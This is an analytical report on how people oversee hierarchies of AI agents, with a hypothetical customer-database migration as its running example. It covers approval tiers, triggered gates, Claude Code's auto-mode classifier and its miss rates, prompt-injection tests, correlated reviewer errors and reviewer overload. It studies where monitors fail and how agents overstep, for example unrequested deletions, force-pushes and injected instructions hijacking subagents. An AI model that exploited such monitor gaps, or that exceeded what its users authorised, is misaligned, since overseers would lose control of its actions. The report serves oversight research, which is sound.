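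Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. "Autonomous" actions are low-risk and reversible and need no review. "Notify" actions carry medium risk and proceed while an operator is notified. "Approve" actions are high-risk or irreversible and wait for a person to approve them. In the migration, reading rows would be autonomous and deleting them would need approval. Copying 500 rows into the new database would probably fall into the first or second tier.

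A companion page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It also warns against sending every action to a person, but its baseline lets only read-only operations proceed without approval and requires one reviewer's approval even for low-risk writes. Applied literally to the migration, this baseline would send almost every copy to a person. To avoid this, AWS lets a reviewer approve a pattern of action once, provided the approval covers a specific command, type of input or resource, and the company can revoke it. The company could use this kind of approval for copies from one named table to another, but not for deletions.

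Both sets of guidance are mainly about critical actions. IMDA mentions reviewing a plan as one example of how approval might work, but its four categories do not include plans as such. AWS's tiers classify what an agent is about to do, so a bad plan made of harmless-looking steps could pass through them. The guidance therefore supports reviewing irreversible actions more strongly than reviewing decisions that shape later work. IMDA's guidance may change soon. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported in October that the government was reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

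### Fixed gates and triggered gates

A fixed gate stops work at a point someone chose before the run, such as after the plan or before any deletion. Critics object that new dangers can appear later. Suppose the migration plan assumes that nobody will use the new database until the end, but the sales team starts early and enters new phone numbers there. A routine copy from the old database would now overwrite them. The company put no gate on copying because copying was harmless when it chose the gates.

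A triggered gate stops work when a condition occurs, wherever the agents are in the plan. *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes triggers for sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* also proposes bringing in a person when specific events occur, instead of reviewing continuously. In the migration, a rule could stop any copy that would overwrite a row changed since the run began.

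Risk triggers can respond to circumstances as well as to the type of action. AWS suggests signals such as how often a request occurs, the time of day and recent anomalies. IMDA cites Tencent's coding agent, which lets a developer approve a command for repeated use. If the developer has approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version also writes an unexpected file, the system can request approval again.

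Uncertainty triggers work only when agents detect their own uncertainty. Anthropic reports that its model stops to check with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. But the worker that left out some French customers detected no uncertainty. A company that used uncertainty as its only trigger would miss confident mistakes like this one, which is a reason to escalate high-risk cases as well, as *Tiered Agentic Oversight* does.

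How well a system chooses what to escalate can matter more than small differences in its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A change of plan is a third kind of trigger. If the orchestrator decides to move support records first after all, the earlier approval no longer covers what the agents are doing. Zhou and colleagues propose a model that recalculates the checkpoints when the remaining steps change. It chooses the checkpoints that minimize the total expected time, based on the chance that each step is correct, the time a person needs to check it and find an error, and the time the agent needs to redo work.

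Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints chosen by this model with 48 people, in simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Participants finished 13.54% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate checks. The study shows that well-placed checks can save time when the agent can redo a bad step. However, the researchers did not compare the model with a good set of fixed checkpoints. The model also measures losses in time, which does not account for a deleted record that nobody can restore.

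*Agent-Native Applications* describes three ways to trigger human review. The written specification sets some checkpoints in advance, individual agents can ask for help, and the orchestrator can start a review when it detects unusual behavior or rising costs. An agent's request goes through the orchestrator, which decides whether a person sees it. This keeps trivial questions away from the reviewer, but an orchestrator that misunderstood the original goal might also dismiss a subagent's well-founded doubt. A company could reduce this risk by letting subagents contact a person directly about deletions and outgoing data.

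AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision on risk, because a language model that reads the same malicious text as the agent might be misled into labeling a dangerous request as safe. AWS would still accept a model's assessment as an extra signal, provided the rules then check it. For instance, the model could add reviews but never remove one that the rules require.

People have to write those rules, and they don't always agree on what is dangerous. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers labelled the risk of 125 agent actions and reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The head of data might want to approve every change to a billing record, while the engineer might consider most changes routine. Whoever answers for the consequences should probably set the threshold, with the engineer advising on how many requests it will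 create.

Triggers can also bring back the overload that selective review was meant to prevent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. At 1,200 actions an hour, a trigger that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions produces about 12 false alarms, which take up 24 minutes of the engineer's hour at two minutes each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and type of risk. When nobody is available, AWS would pass the request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. IMDA also suggests denying the action by default in that case.

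## The case for automated reviewers in the lower layers, with people above them

A company can check all 1,200 actions an hour if automated reviewers do the checking. Under this approach, the reviewers judge briefs and actions before they take effect, while people set the rules, approve the plan and decide the cases that the reviewers pass up to them. It tries to give every layer a reviewer, usually a model, whereas critical-layer review leaves most ordinary actions to logs and samples.

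In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) argues that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once coding sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, whose coding tool now uses a model to do most of this reviewing by default.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode is a setting in Claude Code in which a model called the classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, many actions never reach the classifier. Tools on a fixed allowlist, such as those that read or search files, run without review because they cannot change anything. The user's own rules can allow more, but auto mode suspends rules known to be broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, since version control lets a person inspect them later.

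The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), web requests, edits outside the project and the launch of subagents. It works in two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to give a one-word verdict and to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to allow the action, it runs. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and its second verdict determines whether the action runs.

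The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. It left out the results because they can contain prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

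When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. With the mixture Anthropic chose, the classifier may be unable to tell whether an agent that cancels a job by number looked the number up or invented it.

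Anthropic's *permission modes* describes a later version, in which the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions. The classifier checks subagents at three points. Before a subagent starts, the classifier reviews its brief and can block it. While the subagent works, each of its actions goes through the same steps as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If this last check finds a problem, the report still goes to the agent that started the subagent, with a warning added, so the user may not learn of the problem.

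In the migration, the second layer's order to delete inactive customers should fail the check on briefs. The head of data asked only for tidying, so the deletion was an agent's own choice, and the classifier is instructed to treat such choices as unauthorized until the user approves them.

When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to answer prompts again. In runs with no user present, the March version ended the run at that limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue, without the person who was supposed to handle repeated blocks.

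### Error rates and the move to default

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of actions:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' use of the tool. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an agent, trying to help, went beyond what the user had authorized, and either an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

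At these rates, the first stage alone would wrongly stop about 102 of the migration's 1,200 actions an hour, and both stages together would wrongly stop about five. Adding the second stage makes the tool usable, but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions than the first stage alone. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise, because it is based on about nine misses and is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for users who approved every action carefully.

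Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on March 24 as a research preview for one type of plan. Anthropic opened it to all users on July 10 and made it the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. In late October, it began extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps on those plans. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, although administrators can turn it off.

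Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Among real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, severe harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the sessions, and auto mode was optional then, so the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

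Outside companies also tested the system. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

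Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the latest Claude models, so most of this result comes from the models' own resistance. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026, welcomed the figures but wanted more independent confirmation.

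These later tests did not repeat the one on 52 overeager actions, so they do not show whether the 17% has fallen. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand still applies to much of the migration.

### Passing medical cases up through tiers

Auto mode brings in a person mainly after it has repeatedly blocked actions. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* instead makes escalation part of the normal review. It sends a medical case through up to three tiers of agents, with roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. One agent decides what expertise the case needs, and another assigns the reviewers to tiers. Each reviewer reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasons and whether the case should go to a higher tier.

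A single reviewer's vote or a joint decision by the tier is enough to propose escalating a case. The tier above can accept the case or return it with comments. In the researchers' analysis, the second tier accepted 85.0% of the cases proposed to it and the third accepted 70.1%. A final agent combines the opinions, and the system can request a clinician. Higher agents can therefore turn away a case that a lower one flagged, which saves effort on false alarms but can also discard a valid warning.

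The researchers compared this system with ten other methods, from a single model to groups of agents that vote or debate. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it responded appropriately to 64.6% of prompts designed to provoke unsafe or inaccurate medical answers, against 60.6% for the next-best method. On medical triage decisions it scored 62.0%, against 57.1%. Its leads on two other benchmarks were only about one percentage point, smaller than the reported margins of error. On a fifth, MedSafetyBench, the researchers describe lower scores as safer in the text but treat higher scores as better in the results, so the outcome is hard to interpret.

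The researchers also removed one tier at a time in a test on MedSafetyBench. Performance fell most without the first tier, which seems to support putting good reviewers at the bottom. But that tier had three agents and the top tier only one, so the test partly measures the effect of removing more agents. In a more direct comparison, placing the strongest models in the first tier worked almost as well as using them in every tier, and better than reserving them for the last. A company that wants to save money may therefore do better to use its cheaper models in later tiers than to give them the first review of every action.

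The system tends to ask for a human when its agents are more confident. This is reasonable because the score measures confidence in the risk assessment, not in the treatment, though the researchers call it counterintuitive. An agent that is 95% confident that a patient is in danger has good reason to call a doctor. In the migration, a reviewer that is certain a command would delete the only copy of some records should likewise send it to the engineer.

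Six doctors tested the system on 20 triage cases. They first made their own decisions, then saw the system's recommendation and a diagram of how the agents had reached it. The system alone was right in eight cases (40%). The doctors' feedback raised that to 12 (60%) by correcting four answers without introducing any errors. The doctors alone averaged 51.8%, so the combination did better than either, although four corrected answers are a small basis for a general claim. The doctors also gave feedback on all 20 cases, so the study does not show how well people would do if they saw only the cases that agents chose for them.

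### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Both systems use language models to review language models. In auto mode, the classifier that reviews Claude's work is also a Claude model. If both models misunderstand something in the same way, the review adds little. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* lists among its limitations that agents built on the same model can share errors.

Models from different companies can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These are older models, and forecasting is a different task from reviewing code, but a simple calculation shows why the number matters. If two reviewers each miss a share p of bad actions, and their misses have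 correlation r, the share that gets past both is:

both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, two independent reviewers together miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.2, they miss 2.8% together. At a correlation of 0.77 they miss 7.9%, which is not much better than one reviewer alone.

Choosing a second reviewer from another provider may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers shared errors about as often when they came from different providers as when they came from the same one. Better models may not solve the problem either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, chance would produce about 33%.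 The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, a second model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

One argument for automated review is that a second review can find new faults even when the same model does both. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that pairs of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, meaning that about half of the faults found by either review appeared in both. This figure doesn't account for faults that both reviews missed.

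Another reply is to give less weight to agreement among judges with a record of similar errors, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes. A company could apply this to escalation by counting approval from three similar reviewers as one approval and sending the case to a person if the stakes are high. It would need past cases with known answers to measure how often the reviewers are wrong on the same cases.

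Sharing a model can even be an advantage. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained an observer with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as the agent it reports on. This gave the observer access to the agent's internal computation, and the researchers rewarded answers that matched what the agent did. Outside models trained on the same data did substantially worse. The result is strong evidence that a closely related model can detect behavior that an outsider would miss. It is less relevant to misunderstandings of the user that both models share. An observer could accurately report that an agent deleted the inactive customers and still agree with the agent that "tidy" meant deleting them.

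The evidence a reviewer receives may therefore matter as much as which model it is. The classifier in auto mode is related to the agent, but it never reads the agent's justification for an action. The program that counts French customers in both databases is more independent, because it relies on neither the workers' reasoning nor their reports.

### When a vague request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. A user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent would force-push, overwriting the code's shared history. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

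The problem grows when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. The agents made 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went too far. More than a third of the changes were edits inside the project, which auto mode's classifier does not review. Among the 160 changes it did review, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the rest.

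Ji and colleagues say that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they chose much harder cases. Their test is still relevant to hierarchies, because delegation can make requests vaguer. A check on a lead agent's brief to its workers would compare it with the orchestrator's instruction to "tidy old records", not with everything the head of data said.

Models also vary a lot in how well they recognize consent. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models acting as guards can tell authorized uses of an operation from unauthorized ones. Out of 24 linked pairs of cases, one model judged both cases correctly in 23, and another in only four.

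Anthropic's current rules require more precise consent. To lift a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying a program. But the classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a limit can be lost if the tool shortens a long conversation and drops the message that set it. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule. A rule can also send chosen commands to a person while auto mode handles the rest. If the company did this for every deletion in the old database, a misreading of "tidy" could not by itself delete a customer record.

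Allowing only what the user requested doesn't prevent harm when the user doesn't know what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed because they were exactly what the user had requested. One was a database migration that also deleted three tables. The paper proposes running a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can do no harm, and giving a reviewing model a short report of the effects. With that report, the reviewer blocked the migration. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user wanted. Reading the report did not slow approval, which took a median of 3.2 seconds with it and 3.3 without. The two selected cases show that the method can work, but not how often a reviewer would catch such effects in ordinary use.

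### What people see when a case comes up

People who see only escalations miss what led up to them. The engineer in the migration might hear nothing for two hours and then get a request from one of 40 workers after three blocks in a row. To judge the request, the engineer would need to know what the worker was asked to do, what it had already tried and whether other workers were doing the same thing. The engineer may also lose some of the skill needed to judge such requests after seeing little routine work.

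The doctors in the *Tiered Agentic Oversight* study had much more information. They read the full case and made their own decision before seeing the agents' reasoning. Even so, they agreed only moderately on whether a case needed human oversight, with a reliability score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had no real agreement on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks, with a score slightly below zero. The researchers point out that terms like "safety confidence" are broad and that the diagrams were complex. A full record of the agents' discussion may therefore do little to make up for missing context.

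A short account of an action's consequences could work better. The sandbox reports in *Shall We Approve?* had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, roughly 150 words, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record. The reports were for a model, but an engineer could read one in under a minute. For the migration, the engineer could compare the report with the head of data's original request and the worker's brief. This would show that the request was to tidy the records, while the command would delete every customer with no purchase in five years.

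Better escalation messages still wouldn't show the engineer anything the reviewers approved, so the engineer could also read 20 randomly chosen approvals an hour. At 20 seconds each, this would take about seven minutes. It would catch repeated mistakes and show the engineer what an ordinary copy looks like before they have to decide on an unusual one.

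## The case for slowing or redesigning agents to suit the people who oversee them

Sending a decision to a person helps only if the person can understand it. The engineer in the migration might struggle to review plans, deletions or a sample of approvals after months of watching software do the work. Some researchers therefore propose slower agents, fewer requests, interfaces that make people think before they approve, and regular practice for overseers at the underlying work.

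### The irony of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator took over when something went wrong. Designers who thought operators unreliable tried to replace them with automation, but still left them the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Ironically, a more advanced system can depend more on its operator while leaving that operator less prepared to take over.

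Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the plant for a long time may be inexperienced at running it when they have to take over. A takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal and fresh knowledge of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to act in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the first monitors relied on skills they had learned as manual operators, which later generations would not have.

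Operators also find it hard to monitor the computer. Bainbridge cited research on how quickly attention fails when little happens, and added that keeping a log does not help because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The computer also weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, than operators can check in real time. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must check the computer's decisions in detail, it must work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

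Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent takes over the searching and reasoning that kept its user's judgment sharp. The user then relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. Newcomers may never learn the work. In the migration, an engineer who had only ever approved agents' copies of customer tables might not look for "France" as well as "FR", which someone who had copied the tables by hand might remember to do.

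Training could make careless approval even easier. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success, and tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries. Models trained on those approvals would produce more such summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, and their paper contains no experiment of its own. The evidence they cite for skill loss includes an observational study of doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, brain recordings of people writing essays with a chatbot, and developers' personal accounts. This evidence makes skill loss plausible but doesn't show how quickly it happens to someone supervising a hierarchy of agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has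 to keep track of a plan in progress.

### What happened in a biology laboratory

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society. Passi also co-wrote the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, so the two works are not independent. One site was a computational biology laboratory where scientists turn ordinary research tasks into tests for agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The scientists run the tests and then examine the results and logs, rather than watching the agents continuously.

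In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average the speeds for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the result fell within the allowed margin. The scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded, but they found the problem when they reviewed its steps.

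Auditing worked here because experts checked the method as well as the answer, but it can take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

The task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. For real-time monitoring, the lead researcher showed a plot tracing the tips of the left and right front legs, which alternate when a fly walks. If the lines do not alternate, a viewer can see at a glance that something went wrong earlier in the analysis. But the plot can look fine when the labels are wrong. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame.

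A researcher ran this check on a test task, not in a live monitoring system. It shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but not whether someone could have used it to stop an agent in time. A similar check for the migration would be a chart of customers by country in both databases. The chart would reveal the missing French customers but not the mangled accents in their street names.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to tell the agents. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added details such as intermediate steps and file conventions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt made the run more expensive. The project's supervisor also worried that a maximal prompt could give away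 the solution, so that success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Ordinary users save less effort by delegating a task if they have to write down every detail of the method.

Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene usefully only if they know what an agent can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. In the systems they observed, builders had put more effort into pause buttons and approval prompts than into helping people understand the work. A few cases from one laboratory show that experts who look only at the result can miss when an agent reaches a right answer by a wrong method, but these cases can't show how often agents do this.

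### Changing the interface and the job

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy. The examples in the last column apply them to the migration.

| Remedy | Mainly for | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Developers | Ask people to decide before they see the agent's answer, or to state what an approval assumes | The engineer lists the records to delete before seeing the worker's list |
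| Better-designed decisions | Developers | Set limits on what agents may do alone, group related actions, automate checks that need no judgment | The engineer reviews all the copies from one table together |
| Monitoring of reviews | Both | Track review times and disagreement, plant known errors, audit past decisions | The company checks whether the engineer catches a planted bad deletion |
| Training | Deployers | Practice the work without AI, learn to spot typical errors and one's own fatigue | The engineer writes some copy commands by hand each week |
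| Workload | Deployers | Schedule breaks, rotate tasks, split long jobs into shifts | A second engineer takes over after lunch |
| Roles | Deployers | Choose reviewers who know the work, gain nothing from approving it and have no output targets | The engineer's bonus does not depend on an early finish |

Breaks, rotation, separate roles and planted errors have an advantage over the other measures because they still work when reviewers don't notice their own judgment slipping. Monitoring the reviewers is harder to defend. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. It could also defeat its own purpose, since an engineer whose employer rewards long reviews can leave a request open while answering email.

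Passi and Singh propose letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also want organizations to specify who can halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people time for the job instead of adding it to a full workload.

Deliberate friction has the most direct experimental evidence, and the results are mixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which interfaces that forced people to think changed their behavior but were less pleasant to use. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on AI plans in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. One group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would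 happen if a step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than the "what if" group. But its advantage over the group with no questions could be due to chance, and doing both exercises brought no significant benefit. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so users' preferences don't reliably show which questions work.

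In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, people who examined assumptions instead gave less accurate feedback than people who got no questions. That analysis also reverses the study's raw finding about which tasks were harder, so it may contain a coding error. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence that friction improves how well people review plans.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues against adding the same friction everywhere. Experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required text box. If the deadline stays impossible, filling in the box may leave less time for the most consequential cases.

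### Limits on a reviewer's load

A company can also slow the agents whenever they produce more than its reviewers can handle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load. When requests exceed it, the system has to add a delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, shows why a limit on the reviewer's hours is not enough by itself. Its model tracks the review work left at the end of each period:

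new backlog = max(0, old backlog + new review work − limit)

Suppose a company limits an engineer to 40 minutes of review an hour, and the agents send 25 requests an hour that take two minutes each. That makes 50 minutes of work, so the backlog grows by ten minutes every hour. After four hours the backlog is 40 minutes of work, so a new request waits about an hour. After eight hours the wait is about two hours. The limit protects the engineer's attention, but the queue will keep growing until the agents send fewer requests or someone else helps review them.

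Slowing the agents to 20 requests an hour would stop the backlog from growing but wouldn't clear it. At 15 requests an hour, the engineer would clear a 40-minute backlog in four hours. The company could pause the workers moving support records first, since its plan puts billing records ahead of them. Making each worker wait for its own approval would cap the queue at 40 requests, but only if the orchestrator didn't give the waiting workers other work.

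The age of the oldest request shows whether the queue is too long, but not whether the engineer is reading the requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore also recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each decision, how often they overrule the agents and what share of planted errors they catch.

Airport security also plants errors for screeners to catch, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of bags. When past cases have no agreed answer, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests giving people plenty of time to judge them, then comparing those judgments with what reviewers catch under a normal load.

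Small samples limit what a company can learn from planting errors for reviewers to find. An engineer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, so the company would notice a collapse in attention sooner than a slow decline.

Planting more errors would give a better estimate, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The company would also need to make sure that a planted deletion did not run if the engineer approved it.

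### What slowing the agents costs

Slowing the migration enough for the engineer to review everything would make an hour's work take a full working day, and the company would lose most of the benefit of using agents.

Longer reviews have a cost even when the agents keep their speed. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a reviewer weighs the risk of missing an error against the cost of keeping other tasks waiting. Review is worth starting only when:

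chance of error > cost of waiting ÷ (loss from a missed error × how quickly review reduces the risk)

If waiting does twice as much harm, the chance of error has to be twice as high before a review is worthwhile. A crowded queue makes waits longer, so even an alert reviewer has a reason to skip some requests. This supports sending fewer requests, but it also counts against asking reviewers to spend longer on each one, which would lengthen the queue.

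Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its data come from Claude Code before auto mode existed. New users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching and stepping in.

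Experienced users' more frequent interruptions are some evidence that people adapt, but they don't prove that these users catch more mistakes. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also sells the agents, so it has an interest in rules that don't slow them down.

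Defenders of slowing agents can reply that approvals give no safety if nobody reads the requests, which is the danger Romanchuk and Bondar describe. A company in that position gains nothing worthwhile by keeping both the approvals and the agents' full speed. It could drop the approvals and admit that nobody checks those actions, or slow the agents until somebody can check them.

Giving an engineer more time does not guarantee a good review, since the engineer may still lack the knowledge to spot a bad command. The case for a delay is stronger if it starts when reviewers miss planted errors, or if it applies only to actions nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it sampled from its customers' agents were irreversible, so delaying only those would leave most of the work at full speed.

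Some failures happen too fast for any practical delay to help. Bainbridge thought these needed a reliable automatic response, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. The company could apply the same rule to the old database by giving the agents no permission to delete from it.

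## Whether a check at one layer covers the layers below it

Removing the permission to delete protects the old database no matter which agent makes the mistake. A review covers less, because it can stop only mistakes that are visible at the layer being reviewed. If most harm starts in the plan, an engineer who approves only good plans prevents most of it. But a good plan can still end in bad records if the lead agents and workers add many errors of their own.

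Researchers who traced failures in agent systems disagree about how many start with the orchestrator, the top layer. Their estimates range from under a fifth to perhaps two-thirds, so even by the highest estimate, about a third of failures start in the layers below.

### Splitting a long task into parts that people can judge

Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to train a hierarchy with human feedback, not how to supervise one while it works. They assume people can give reliable feedback only on short outputs, so they split a task of H_h × H_l steps between two levels. A high-level policy (a rule for choosing what to do next) sets H_h goals in sequence, and low-level policies take H_l steps to reach each goal. In their example, the high-level policy chooses the arguments of an essay and the low-level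 policies write them out.

If the migration ran its 24 briefs in sequence, with 50 actions each, it would take 24 × 50 = 1,200 steps, but nobody would have to judge more than 50 at a time.

With numerical ratings, feedback on the low level is enough. People score what each low-level policy did, and the training algorithm uses those scores to learn which goals were worth setting. Yan and Lipton proved that the shortfalls on the subtasks add up instead of multiplying. Suppose each action can earn one point and each brief falls half a point short of its possible 50, or 1%. The whole migration then falls about 12 points short of 1,200, which is also 1%.

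This result offers little support for reviewing only the plan, since here the feedback on the bottom layer also trains the top one. The method doesn't save any reading either, because people still rate all 24 stretches of 50 steps in each training run. It therefore helps when outputs are too long to judge, but not when there are too many of them.

Preferences are harder to learn from than ratings. If people say only which of two attempts is better, low-level comparisons can show that one way of copying French addresses beats another, but not whether copying addresses was a better goal than merging duplicates. Yan and Lipton proved that in some tasks no number of low-level comparisons can show which goal is better, so people may also have to compare high-level plans.

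A reviewer comparing plans has to assume something about how well the agents will carry them out. Assuming perfect execution is easier, but it misleads when the agents fall short. Judging plans by the agents' current ability is more accurate, but the reviewer has to keep track of that ability as it changes. By Yan and Lipton's bounds, halving the part of the error that comes from low-level data takes 16 times as many low-level comparisons if the reviewer assumes perfect execution, and four times as many if the reviewer goes by current ability. An engineer approving a migration plan faces a similar choice, because moving all the addresses in one pass is a good plan only if the workers handle country names well.

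The proofs also assume that some low-level policy can reach every goal with certainty. The algorithm for ratings gives a large bonus for reaching the goal. In the migration, this bonus would be at least 2,400 points, twice the maximum for the whole task. The high-level policy can then plan as if each subtask will reach its goal.

The guarantee fails without that assumption. Suppose a brief tells a worker to convert every country name to a code, but some old rows have no country. The worker could not finish, however well trained, and the next brief, which sorts customers by code, would start from incomplete data that the plan did not allow for. The guarantee also compares the agents only with the best they could do under the goals someone chose. If one of those goals is to delete inactive customers, a perfectly trained hierarchy will delete them even if the goal is a mistake.

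### Masking and the case for correcting upstream first

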